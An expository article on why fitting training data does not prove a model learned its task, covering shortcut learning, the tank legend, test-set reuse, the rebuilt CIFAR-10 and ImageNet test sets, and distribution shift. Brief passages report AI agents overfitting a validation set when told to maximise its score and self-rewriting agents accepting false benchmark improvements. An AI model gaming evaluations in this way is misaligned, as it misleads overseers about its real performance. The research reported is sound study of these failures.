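# Why a model that fits its training data may not have learned the underlying task

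## Supervised learning and the inference from a good score to a learned task

Supervised learning is the most common way to build a predictor from data. People collect examples with their answers, such as emails sorted into spam and not spam or scanned digits labelled with the right number, and a computer program searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. They hope the rule will also be right about emails and digits that nobody has labelled. To check, they hold back some of the labelled examples, run the finished program on them and count the mistakes. If there are few, they usually conclude that the program has learned to recognise spam or read digits. They are inferring an ability from a score on one collection of examples, and that inference depends on assumptions that the score does not establish.

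### Fitting a model and checking it

Each example pairs an input x, such as the pixels of an image, with a label y. A model is a function f that guesses the label from the input. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most recent progress, f is a chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how wrong each guess is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. When the label is a quantity, a common choice is the squared difference between the guess and the label.

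What the builders would like to make small is the expected loss, or risk,

R(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) ],

where the average runs over the data distribution P(x, y), the process, described by probabilities, that produces inputs and labels together. If they knew P they would have nothing to learn. They could write the best classifier down directly, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out: for every input, choose the more probable label. But nobody knows P. So the builders put an average over their n examples in its place,

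R_S(f) = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ],

and look for the f that makes this as small as possible among all the functions their kind of model can express. This is empirical risk minimisation, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as exactly that, carried out over sets of neural networks. The search goes in small steps. The training program picks an example at random, works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss on it, moves all of them slightly that way, and goes on to another example. (A plain count of mistakes gives the program no direction to move in, because a tiny change of the weights hardly ever flips an answer, so in practice training minimises a smoother stand-in for the count.)

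Low loss on the training examples is cheap. A lookup table that stores every training input with its label has a loss of zero and is useless for any input it does not contain. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the difficulty as a tautology:

R(f) = R_S(f) + [ R(f) − R_S(f) ].

Training reduces the first term but can leave the bracket, known as the generalisation gap, large. To check the gap, builders usually shuffle the collection, set part of it aside and train only on the rest. The average loss on the held-out part estimates R(f), and the estimate's accuracy depends on how many examples that part contains. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The practice became established in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency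 of the US defence department, had tired of grand promises about artificial intelligence and began to favour concrete problems with public data and scoring on unseen examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recount that history and ask, as philosophers of science, what conclusions such scores justify.

The i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, is the usual justification for treating the held-out score as an estimate of R(f). *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates it with a pollster who repeatedly picks voters uniformly at random from everyone eligible to vote in the United States. Even there, some people can't be reached and others decline to answer, and for a random sample of spoken English sentences it is hard to say what the population is. Von Luxburg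 and Schölkopf accept the assumption for digits written by many different people but reject it for drug discovery, where laboratory tests of a compound are expensive, so chemists label only a few carefully chosen compounds. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that nobody can test the assumption directly.

Shuffling the collection before splitting it makes the training part and the held-out part resemble each other, but it doesn't make the collection resemble anything outside it. For example, shuffling and splitting a set of hand-picked compounds produces two sets of hand-picked compounds.

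People who speak of "the data" therefore tend not to distinguish the training examples, the distribution they came from, and the task. In MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, the training examples are a finite list of images. The distribution is what repeating the collection indefinitely would produce, with the same kinds of writers, scanner and cropping. The task is what the builders want done, across all the cases where they want it done, which might be reading the numbers on parcels even when they are smudged or at an angle. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, and researchers regard it as essentially solved, but that score measures performance on the distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a conclusion about the task also requires showing that the learning problem captures what matters in the task, that the data represent its classes adequately,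 and that the metric reflects success at it. They borrow an image from educational testing in which each of these steps is a span of a bridge, and the conclusion fails if any one span does.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with a small problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Each picture is 200 by 200 pixels and contains a single star or moon. In the 4,000 training pictures, half stars and half moons, every star is in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon is in the top left or bottom right. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units on these pictures. It labelled all the training pictures correctly and had no trouble with new pictures made the same way, but it got only 51.0% right on 2,000 pictures in which the shapes could appear anywhere.

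At least three rules separate the classes in the training pictures. One uses shape, which most people would say was the point of the exercise, another uses size (the moons are smaller, so counting white pixels works), and a third uses location. Such a network can apply the location rule simply by adding up the brightness in the two star quarters, subtracting the brightness in the other two, and answering "star" if the result is positive. Once the positions are random, this rule gets half the stars and half the moons wrong, and on 2,000 pictures chance can shift a score of 50% by a point or so. A pure location rule would therefore score about 51.0%. The result is also evidence against the pixel count, which would have kept working wherever the shapes lay.

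In every held-out picture from the original recipe, the star is in a star quarter. The shape rule, the size rule and the location rule give the same answer on each picture, so they get the same score, and this would still be true with four million pictures instead of four thousand. The rules give different answers only on pictures that the recipe never produces.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image and so depends little on location. It scored 100% on both the training pictures and the pictures with randomised positions. The network may have learned shape, but it may instead have counted white pixels, since the moons were still smaller than the stars. It is fairly well suited to counting pixels because it averages its filter responses over the whole picture. Telling the two explanations apart would require pictures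 with randomised sizes, which the paper mentions as the way to catch a pixel counter.

The paper sorts rules into classes that nest inside one another. The widest contains every rule whatever, most of them hopeless even on the training data. Inside it lie the rules that fit the training examples, inside those the rules that also do well on held-out examples, and innermost the intended rule, which goes on working when an incidental relation in the data breaks. A shortcut is a rule that does well on held-out data and fails when such a relation breaks. For the stars and moons the scores would come out like this:

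| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures, same recipe | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised, positions as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" whenever any pixel is white | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Memorised list of training pictures | perfect | chance | chance | chance |
| Location | perfect | perfect | chance | perfect |
| Number of white pixels | perfect | perfect | perfect | about chance |
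| Shape | perfect | perfect | perfect | perfect |

The memorised list is an extreme case of overfitting, which means doing well on the training examples but badly on held-out examples from the same distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a milder example, in which someone measures the force needed to drag objects of various weights over a rough surface and plots the results. A complicated curve can pass through every point, while a straight line misses most of them slightly. If the true law is a straight line, the curve will be far off between the points. A few held-out measurements would reveal the error, and more training measurements would reduce it. Neither remedy works for the location rule, because location goes with label in every picture the recipe can make. The network has learned a real regularity of the distribution, so more pictures of the same sort only confirm it.

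### The tank story

For decades people in the field have taught this lesson with a story about tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, told in 2008, researchers working for the US Army had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set, and it labelled all the remaining photographs correctly. The Pentagon then tested it on other photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Like the location rule, this rule worked perfectly on both the training and the held-out photographs but failed on photographs from elsewhere.

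The events in the tank story probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many retellings and found no original behind them. When a retelling cites a source, the citations soon end, typically at Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, who put the story in print in 1992. In his version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud, the reverse of Yudkowsky's version. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in 2011 in which the photos differed because someone had developed two rolls of film differently, not because of the weather. Other versions involve plywood tanks or the 1991 Gulf War.

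The legend probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks with a random net and had suggested that the net was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever checked. Branwen connects the talk with work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Kanal later recalled that their tank recogniser worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the same research describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so the recogniser is unlikely to have been merely detecting sunshine. Branwen's account of how Fredkin's remark became the printed legend is partly guesswork, but a real failure that so many people retold should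 have left at least one first-hand account.

Branwen also noticed that the tellers disagree about what went wrong. In some versions the network already fails on held-out photographs, which would make it a story about overfitting. Those versions make no sense if the researchers split their photographs at random, because the held-out photographs would have had the same weather as the training photographs, and a weather detector would have passed. Branwen thinks that biased datasets are a real problem which the legend exaggerates, and that people should cite real cases instead. Geirhos and colleagues, who think shortcuts are everywhere, describe real cases, including a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital a scan came from.

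### Two arguments from a good score

Someone who trusts a model because of its held-out score may be relying on either of two quite different arguments.

One of them is about sampling. The held-out examples are a random sample from P and played no part in training, so the average loss on P is close to the loss on them. Add the same-conditions premise, that the conditions of use (the inputs, people, equipment and decisions the model meets once it is at work) follow P as well. Add the right-label premise, that the recorded label is the outcome or judgement the builders care about. Write Q for the distribution in use and Y* for what the builders care about, and the argument is a short chain:

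E_Q[ loss(f(X), Y*) ] = E_Q[ loss(f(X), Y) ] = E_P[ loss(f(X), Y) ] ≈ average loss on the held-out examples.

The first equality follows from the right-label premise, the second from the same-conditions premise, and the last step from random sampling. None of these steps depends on how f arrives at its answers. If stars always stay in their quarters, a location detector works as well as a shape detector, and there would be little reason to object that it had not learned about stars. The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is about an average, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on some rare kind of case.

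The inference is weak because its two added premises are claims about the world outside the collection, which held-out examples cannot test. Geirhos and colleagues write that the i.i.d. assumption is "rarely justified" in real settings, and quote a description of it as "the big lie in machine learning". That may be too sweeping, since a post office that reads similar envelopes from month to month comes fairly close to satisfying the assumption.

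The other argument is for cases where the conditions of use are known to differ from the data. It runs roughly as follows: the network classified every held-out photograph correctly, so it has learned what a tank looks like; tanks look like tanks in any weather; so it will work in the rain. Sampling cannot support this conclusion, because none of the sampled photographs were taken in rain. The argument depends on the right-rule premise, the claim that the model relies on relations that still hold when conditions change.

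A held-out score cannot support that premise by itself, and for the stars and moons one can say exactly why. By Bayes' rule,

odds of shape against location, given the score = odds before the score × P(score | shape rule) / P(score | location rule).

Both rules lead to a perfect held-out score, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The score rules out the memorised list and the many rules that never fitted the data, but it can't distinguish between the rules that remain. Someone who knows that the network is convolutional starts with different odds, and can reasonably take a perfect score as a sign that the network uses shape or size. That inference relies on knowledge of the network's inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer one fitting rule to another. The other way to change the odds is to make pictures for which the rules give different answers, as Geirhos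 and colleagues did.

The right-label premise is still needed even when the right-rule premise holds. Suppose the labels on the tank photographs came from an Army log of where tanks were each day, and the log was sometimes wrong. A network might learn a rule that predicts the log reliably in any weather and still miss tanks.

Why do people slide into the argument about rules so easily? Geirhos and colleagues blame a tacit assumption that whoever performs like a human must be going about it like a human. They tell of rats that found their way through a maze apparently by subtle differences of colour, which was surprising in an animal whose eyes barely register colour. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls. (The anecdote reached the paper as a personal communication from the early 1990s, which a later email confirmed, so it is better sourced than the tanks, though not by as much as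 one would like.)

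## What a good test score proves

The sampling argument used the average loss on the held-out examples to approximate the average loss over the whole distribution P. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that bounds how far apart those two averages are likely to be. It applies to any model, from a straight line to a network with billions of weights, and doesn't require knowing P.

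### The margin around a score

Take a finished model f and a random sample of n test examples from P that had no influence on f. Write R(f) for the true error, the share of all cases from P that f gets wrong, and R_T(f) for the share it gets wrong among the n test examples. For any margin ε,

Pr( |R_T(f) − R(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²).

Pr is the chance over the draw of the test set. Another random draw would have produced another R_T(f), and the left-hand side is the share of such draws in which the measured error misses the true error by more than ε. To use the inequality, people decide how often they can accept being misled, call that chance δ, and solve for the margin:

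ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69 and ε is about 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. So if a model gets 800 of the 10,000 wrong, its true error lies between about 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. The margin is cautious because it has to hold for every possible error rate. For an error near 8%, an exact binomial calculation gives a margin of about half a percentage point either way.

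### Many models, one test set

Builders rarely test only one model. Suppose they have 1,000 finished models and score them all on the same 10,000 examples. Some of the scores will probably be lucky, and the model at the top of the list is more likely than most to have had that luck. The usual repair is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. Giving each of k models an equal share of δ yields

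ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ),

which for k = 1,000 is 0.023. With 95% confidence, all thousand measured errors are within about 2.3 points of the true ones, including that of whichever model the builders pick. Because k sits inside a logarithm, a million models would widen the margin only to 3.0 points.

The calculation assumes that the models were chosen before anyone saw a score. In practice, people look at the scores, drop the models that did badly and build the next ones on those that did well, so the later models depend on the test examples. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, even if people see only the scores and never the examples.

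In an extreme case, the simple bound can fail badly. Suppose the labels "yes" and "no" are equally common, and someone submits 1,000 rules that each assign a fixed but random answer to every input. Every rule has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score on 10,000 test examples typically differs from that by about half a point. The submitter reverses every rule that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. Each rule is now right on about 50.4% of these test examples, and the majority vote is right on about 60% of them, but it is still right on only half of new inputs. Its test score is therefore about ten points too high, while the bound for 1,001 fixed models allowed an error of 2.3 points. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised an attack of this kind in 2015.

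The union bound failed because the final rule was not on any list. Each of the thousand scores determined whether a rule was reversed, so the final vote could have turned out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Replacing k with that number gives a margin of about 19 points, which is large enough to cover the error in the test score. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses the same reasoning to show that the margin stays small if the feedback could have led to only a few different models. In one of its set-ups, the developer learns only whether each attempt beat the best so far. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test examples, there are about 14 million possible feedback histories by the seventh improvement, and the margin is 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the first model.

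Ordinary reuse of a test set appears to do little damage, according to most of the evidence so far. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that found little sign of severe overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as how far the weights move at each step. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings and picked the best one twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its test score. On CIFAR-10, one of their five benchmarks and a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, both methods picked the same settings in nearly half of the runs. Tuning on the test set did inflate scores, but usually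 by less than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of models barely changed when all of them had the same advantage. These results are reassuring about choosing the best model but less informative about long chains of choices, because the 30 combinations were drawn at random and did not depend on earlier scores.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that the results are mild because successful recipes are short. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets with repeated feedback from a validation set. They then compressed each recipe into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agents largely matched the original performance. In another test, the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation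 result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, but those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt.

Allouah and Duchi show that reusing a benchmark's test data is riskier when the benchmark reports many criteria, because many more submissions can then be the best at something. They attacked four language model benchmarks, using up to 32,768 submissions. When attempts received scores on many criteria, an average of 95% produced a false winner, a model that came first on the reused test data but not on fresh data. With a single overall score, the figure was 49%. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites recent work on agents that rewrite themselves and keep whichever version scores better on a fixed benchmark, a process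 that often accepts false improvements.

### What the margin leaves out

Even a test set that nobody has reused shows only how accurate the model is on average. Suppose a group makes up 1% of cases and the model gets all of them wrong. Those errors lower accuracy by one point, which is less than the 1.4-point margin around the score. Counting the group's errors separately would reveal this total failure, but it would measure a partial failure poorly, because a random test set of 10,000 contains only about 100 cases from the group, and the margin for 100 examples is nearly 14 points. To measure the group's error rate as precisely as the overall rate, the builders would need about a million random examples, or 10,000 collected from that group.

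Real collections have plenty of small groups. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, traced the pictures in CIFAR-10 to the search keywords that had produced them. About 0.3% came from the keyword "alley cat", so a classifier could mislabel every alley cat and lose about 0.3 of a point. (The most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", which may surprise anyone hoping to use the result at an ordinary airport.)

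The margin also holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. *Learning From Data*, Abu-Mostafa's lecture course at Caltech, illustrates this with the 1948 US presidential election. A newspaper announced that Thomas Dewey had won after he decisively led its telephone poll, but Harry Truman, the sitting president, won the election. The margin was calculated correctly, but telephones were expensive in 1948, so the poll measured the opinion of people who could afford one. Calling ten times as many of them would have measured that group's opinion more precisely without making the sample represent all voters.

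The inequality uses only the number of right and wrong answers, so the location rule for stars and moons has the same margin as the shape rule.

### Rebuilding two famous test sets

Recht and colleagues tested in practice whether reuse spoils a test set and whether the distributions stay the same. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years, so if reuse spoils test sets, it should have spoiled these two. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation pictures, so the team rebuilt that part.

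For CIFAR-10, they went back to the original source, Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web pictures sorted by keyword. They took the 25 most common keywords in each class and chose new pictures in the same proportions. One author labelled the pictures using the instruction sheet given to the students who had labelled the originals, and another checked the labels, as the original researchers had done. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 2,000 pictures.

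For ImageNet they downloaded 208,145 candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied almost all of the validation pictures, taking them from the period just after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, viewed grids of 48 pictures and selected those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation pictures, so the team could measure how often the same workers selected those. For each class the team then chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies had a similar spread to those of the originals, and afterwards reviewed all 10,000 by hand. At one stage about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues, and the team replaced some of these. They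 ran no classifier on the new pictures until the sets were complete.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Rebuilt | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, a standard network | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
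| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152, a standard network | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, from 2012 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Yet the models stayed in almost the same order. On CIFAR-10 the top four kept their places. On ImageNet the first model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but both had the same new score to one decimal place. A straight line fit the relation between old and new scores well. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet.

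To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write T and P for the old test set and its distribution, and T′ and P′ for the new ones. Then

R_T − R_T′ = (R_T − R_P) + (R_P − R_P′) + (R_P′ − R_T′).

R_P′ − R_T′ is ordinary sampling error in the new test set, which with 10,000 pictures is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence. Overuse of the old test set would appear in R_T − R_P, because the model would score better on that set than on the distribution it was drawn from. R_P − R_P′ is the change in performance due to the difference between the two distributions.

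Their main argument against overuse is based on the slope of the line. The later, better models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test pictures. If that tuning had produced much of their advantage, the advantage should have shrunk on pictures nobody had tuned on, but it grew. Some of this growth may come from measuring in percentage points, since a model near 100% makes so few errors that even a large proportional increase takes few points off its score. The best CIFAR-10 network's error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest model's roughly doubled. Still, the ranking and much of the later models' lead survived, which would be hard to explain if the lead had come from fitting the old test pictures.

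Recht and colleagues concede that overuse might have caused roughly the same drop in every model's score, which would leave the slope unchanged. Another of their checks makes that less likely. They set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, moved the old test pictures into the training set and retrained three networks, repeating this for each fifth. If overuse had made the old test pictures unusually easy, scores on the set-aside pictures should have fallen. One network, which had scored 93.6% on the old test set, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the set-aside pictures, compared with 84.9% on the rebuilt set. About 8% of the old test pictures closely resembled a training picture, but these near-duplicates explain less than one point of the drop.

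The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions, and the ImageNet team found that a small change in how pictures were selected could produce a large difference. They assembled two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, again checking the labels by hand. On the set with the ten most frequently selected pictures per class, the models' average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original validation set. On the set with random pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. On the first new set, which matched the original's selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. The team concluded that the models had trouble with slightly harder pictures. People may not have the same trouble. In a small experiment, nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for the models in the old and new CIFAR-10 sets, and on average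 they scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

### The reply about ImageNet

But the matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original, and its average selection frequency was 73%, slightly above the original's 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the matching had gone wrong, because the judgements of about ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is.

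Engstrom and colleagues explain the error with two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that, like the rigged ones, landed heads every time. The two groups now have the same record, but the next ten flips would show that the chosen coins are still fair. In the same way, the raw Flickr candidates included many poor pictures, and some of them got a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality check, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be deserved. Matching on selection frequency therefore produced a new set of pictures that were less recognisable than the originals. In the researchers' simple mathematical model of the process, with one plausible choice of numbers and ten workers per picture, the supposedly matched set is 71%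 ImageNet-quality pictures and 29% unfiltered Flickr pictures.

They then showed both sets to new workers, 40 for each picture. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the rebuilt ones 80.7%, so the rebuilt set, which had led by two points, now trailed by 4.5. Both figures were higher than before, probably because they screened their workers and paid them more. Redoing the matching on the original team's data with five workers per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

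Reweighting the new pictures by the new selection frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on forty workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for that noise with a statistical model left a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. The correction therefore removes the evidence that later ImageNet models improved more on the new pictures than on the original ones, but it gives no sign that they improved less. The remaining 3.6 points could come from differences between workers, a change over the years in what workers accept, other differences between the pictures, or some overuse of the original test set.

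The correction does not change the models' scores on the rebuilt set, which were about 12 points lower than on the original. Engstrom and colleagues found that a difference between the two sets of pictures accounts for most of that drop. Their analysis does not apply to the CIFAR-10 result, because nobody matched selection frequencies there.

### Sampling the same distribution twice

Recht and colleagues aimed only to match the original data, and they had its sources, instructions and labelled pictures to work from. They still ended up with a distribution on which models scored many points lower, and another team had to collect new labels to find out how much of the ImageNet drop came from the matching. The 1.4-point margin doesn't account for such a difference between distributions. People who deploy a model usually have far less control over the data it receives, so they need separate evidence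 that it will be used under the same conditions as the test.

Such a difference can also be hard to see. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test pictures from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. The networks had only 3,200 pictures to learn from, so they may have missed something. But a builder who ran the same check, or looked through both sets, could easily have concluded that the sets were interchangeable.

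Recht and colleagues recommend that the makers of future benchmarks create a "super hold-out" by setting aside a random part of the original collection and keeping it hidden for several years. Because those pictures would come from the same distribution as the original test set, any drop in accuracy on them beyond sampling error would be due to overuse of that test set.

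## When the conditions of use differ from the training data

A very good score on held-out data is little help to a hospital that buys a model trained on other hospitals' patients, because its own patients, laboratory and doctors' habits may all differ from those behind the training data. Researchers call a difference between the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q a distribution shift. How much the shift harms the model's performance, and the chance of correcting for it, depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

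### Covariate, label and concept shift

The distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) describes how likely each label is for a given input. P(y) describes how common each label is, and P(x | y) describes how inputs with a given label are distributed.

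Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. (Statisticians call an input a covariate.) A post office might train a digit reader on ordinary mail, which mostly has printed addresses, and then use it in the week before Christmas, when far more people address their mail by hand. The mix of images changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same.

Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu in January than in July, but flu causes much the same symptoms in both months.

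Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. A model that learned in 2015 to predict a flat's rent from its size and address will get the same flat's rent wrong today. Tian (2024, *Lecture 2*) calls this kind of shift posterior drift.

These kinds of shift overlap. When flu becomes rarer, a patient with a fever is also less likely to have flu, so P(y | x) changes too. Calling the change a label shift assumes that P(x | y) stayed fixed, which is sensible here because flu causes fever in the same way all year. Moving a model to another hospital can change all four quantities at once.

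### The same test in two clinics

Label shift can make most of a model's alarms false without changing its sensitivity or specificity. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If a specialist clinic where 30% of patients are ill tests 1,000 people, the test flags 270 of the 300 ill patients and 70 of the 700 healthy ones. About 79% of its alarms are right, a share called its precision, or positive predictive value. If a general practice where 1% of patients are ill tests 1,000 people, the test flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so its precision is only about 8%.

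The test still tells ill people from healthy ones as well as it did before. Its accuracy is 90% in both places, although a rule that declared everybody healthy would score 99% at the general practice. Medical researchers more often report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC would not change either, because it compares one ill patient with one healthy patient and so doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

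If nothing but P(y) has changed, the correction is simple:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of illness before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

In both clinics, the test flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 9. The odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7 in the clinic where 30% of patients are ill, and from 1:99 to 1:11 in the one where 1% are. A clinic can also estimate its illness rate without diagnosing anybody. If a share π of patients is ill, the test flags 0.1 + 0.8π of all patients, so an alarm rate of 34% implies that 30% are ill. But the alarm rate would also be about 34% if only 1% were ill and a badly stored batch of tests flagged a third of healthy people. The calculation would still give 30%, and the clinic could tell the two cases apart only by diagnosing patients.

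### Reweighting the examples

Importance weighting extends this kind of correction to any shift whose size is known. An average over Q equals a weighted average over P:

E_Q[ loss(f(X), Y) ] = E_P[ w(X, Y) × loss(f(X), Y) ], where w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y).

Importance weighting counts each training example in proportion to how common it is in use relative to the training data, so an example that is twice as common in use counts twice. Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both settings and cancels, which leaves the weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x), where Q is the distribution of inputs in use and P is their distribution in the training data. Developers can estimate this ratio from unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

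Suppose 90% of the post office's labelled images are printed and 10% are handwritten, and its digit reader gets 1% of the printed digits and 12% of the handwritten ones wrong. The held-out error is then 2.1%. If 70% of digits are handwritten before Christmas, the post office can estimate the error for that period by giving each printed image a weight of 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, and each handwritten one a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The weighted error is 8.7%, which is a good estimate if people's Christmas handwriting is like their handwriting at other times. It is noisier than the original estimate because a tenth of the images now carry 70% of the weight. By a standard rule of thumb, 10,000 images weighted like this give an estimate about as precise as 2,000 unweighted ones would. Engstrom and colleagues used the same idea when they reweighted the rebuilt ImageNet pictures by selection frequency.

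Importance weighting fails where the training data have no examples, because computing the weight would require dividing by zero and there is no labelled example to apply it to. In the stars and moons problem, half of the pictures with randomised positions, such as those with a star in the top left, never occur under the original recipe. The other half do occur, and each gets a weight of 1/2. The location rule classifies every labelled picture correctly, so its estimated error is 0%, even though it gets half of the new pictures wrong. Correct weights should average 1 over the training distribution. Here they average 1/2, which at least shows that half of the pictures the model will meet are of kinds missing from the training data.

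### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied people who have plenty of labelled examples from P but few or none from Q. For problems with two labels, their best-known bound is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ.

R_P(f) is the model's error on the training distribution, which the held-out score estimates. D measures how much the two input distributions differ, based on the rules that a model of the chosen kind could express. Any two such rules, h and h′, disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and D is the largest difference between these rates for any pair. Papers such as *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) write D as half of the HΔH-divergence. λ is the smallest total error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single rule h of the chosen kind achieves.

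The proof is short. Let h* be the rule with that smallest total error.

1. Wherever f is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Hence R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Pr_Q[f ≠ h*].
2. By the definition of D, f and h* disagree at most D more often under Q than under P.
3. Wherever they disagree under P, one of them is wrong, so Pr_P[f ≠ h*] ≤ R_P(f) + R_P(h*).

Adding these together gives R_P(f) + D + R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

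Suppose the only available rules for the stars and moons are shape and location, P is the original recipe, and Q has randomised positions. Both rules make no errors under P, so they never disagree there. They disagree on half of the pictures under Q, so D is 1/2. The shape rule is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The bound on error under Q is therefore 50% for both rules, although the location rule's actual error is 50% and the shape rule's is zero. A worst-case bound like this can show that a rule may fail under Q, but it can't identify the better rule.

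Computing D requires only inputs, because whether two rules disagree doesn't depend on the true labels. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the computation may still be difficult, since it involves a search over all pairs of rules. Researchers commonly train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart and take failure as a sign that D is small. This can mislead them. Such classifiers could barely tell the old CIFAR-10 pictures from the new ones, but every model did worse on the new ones.

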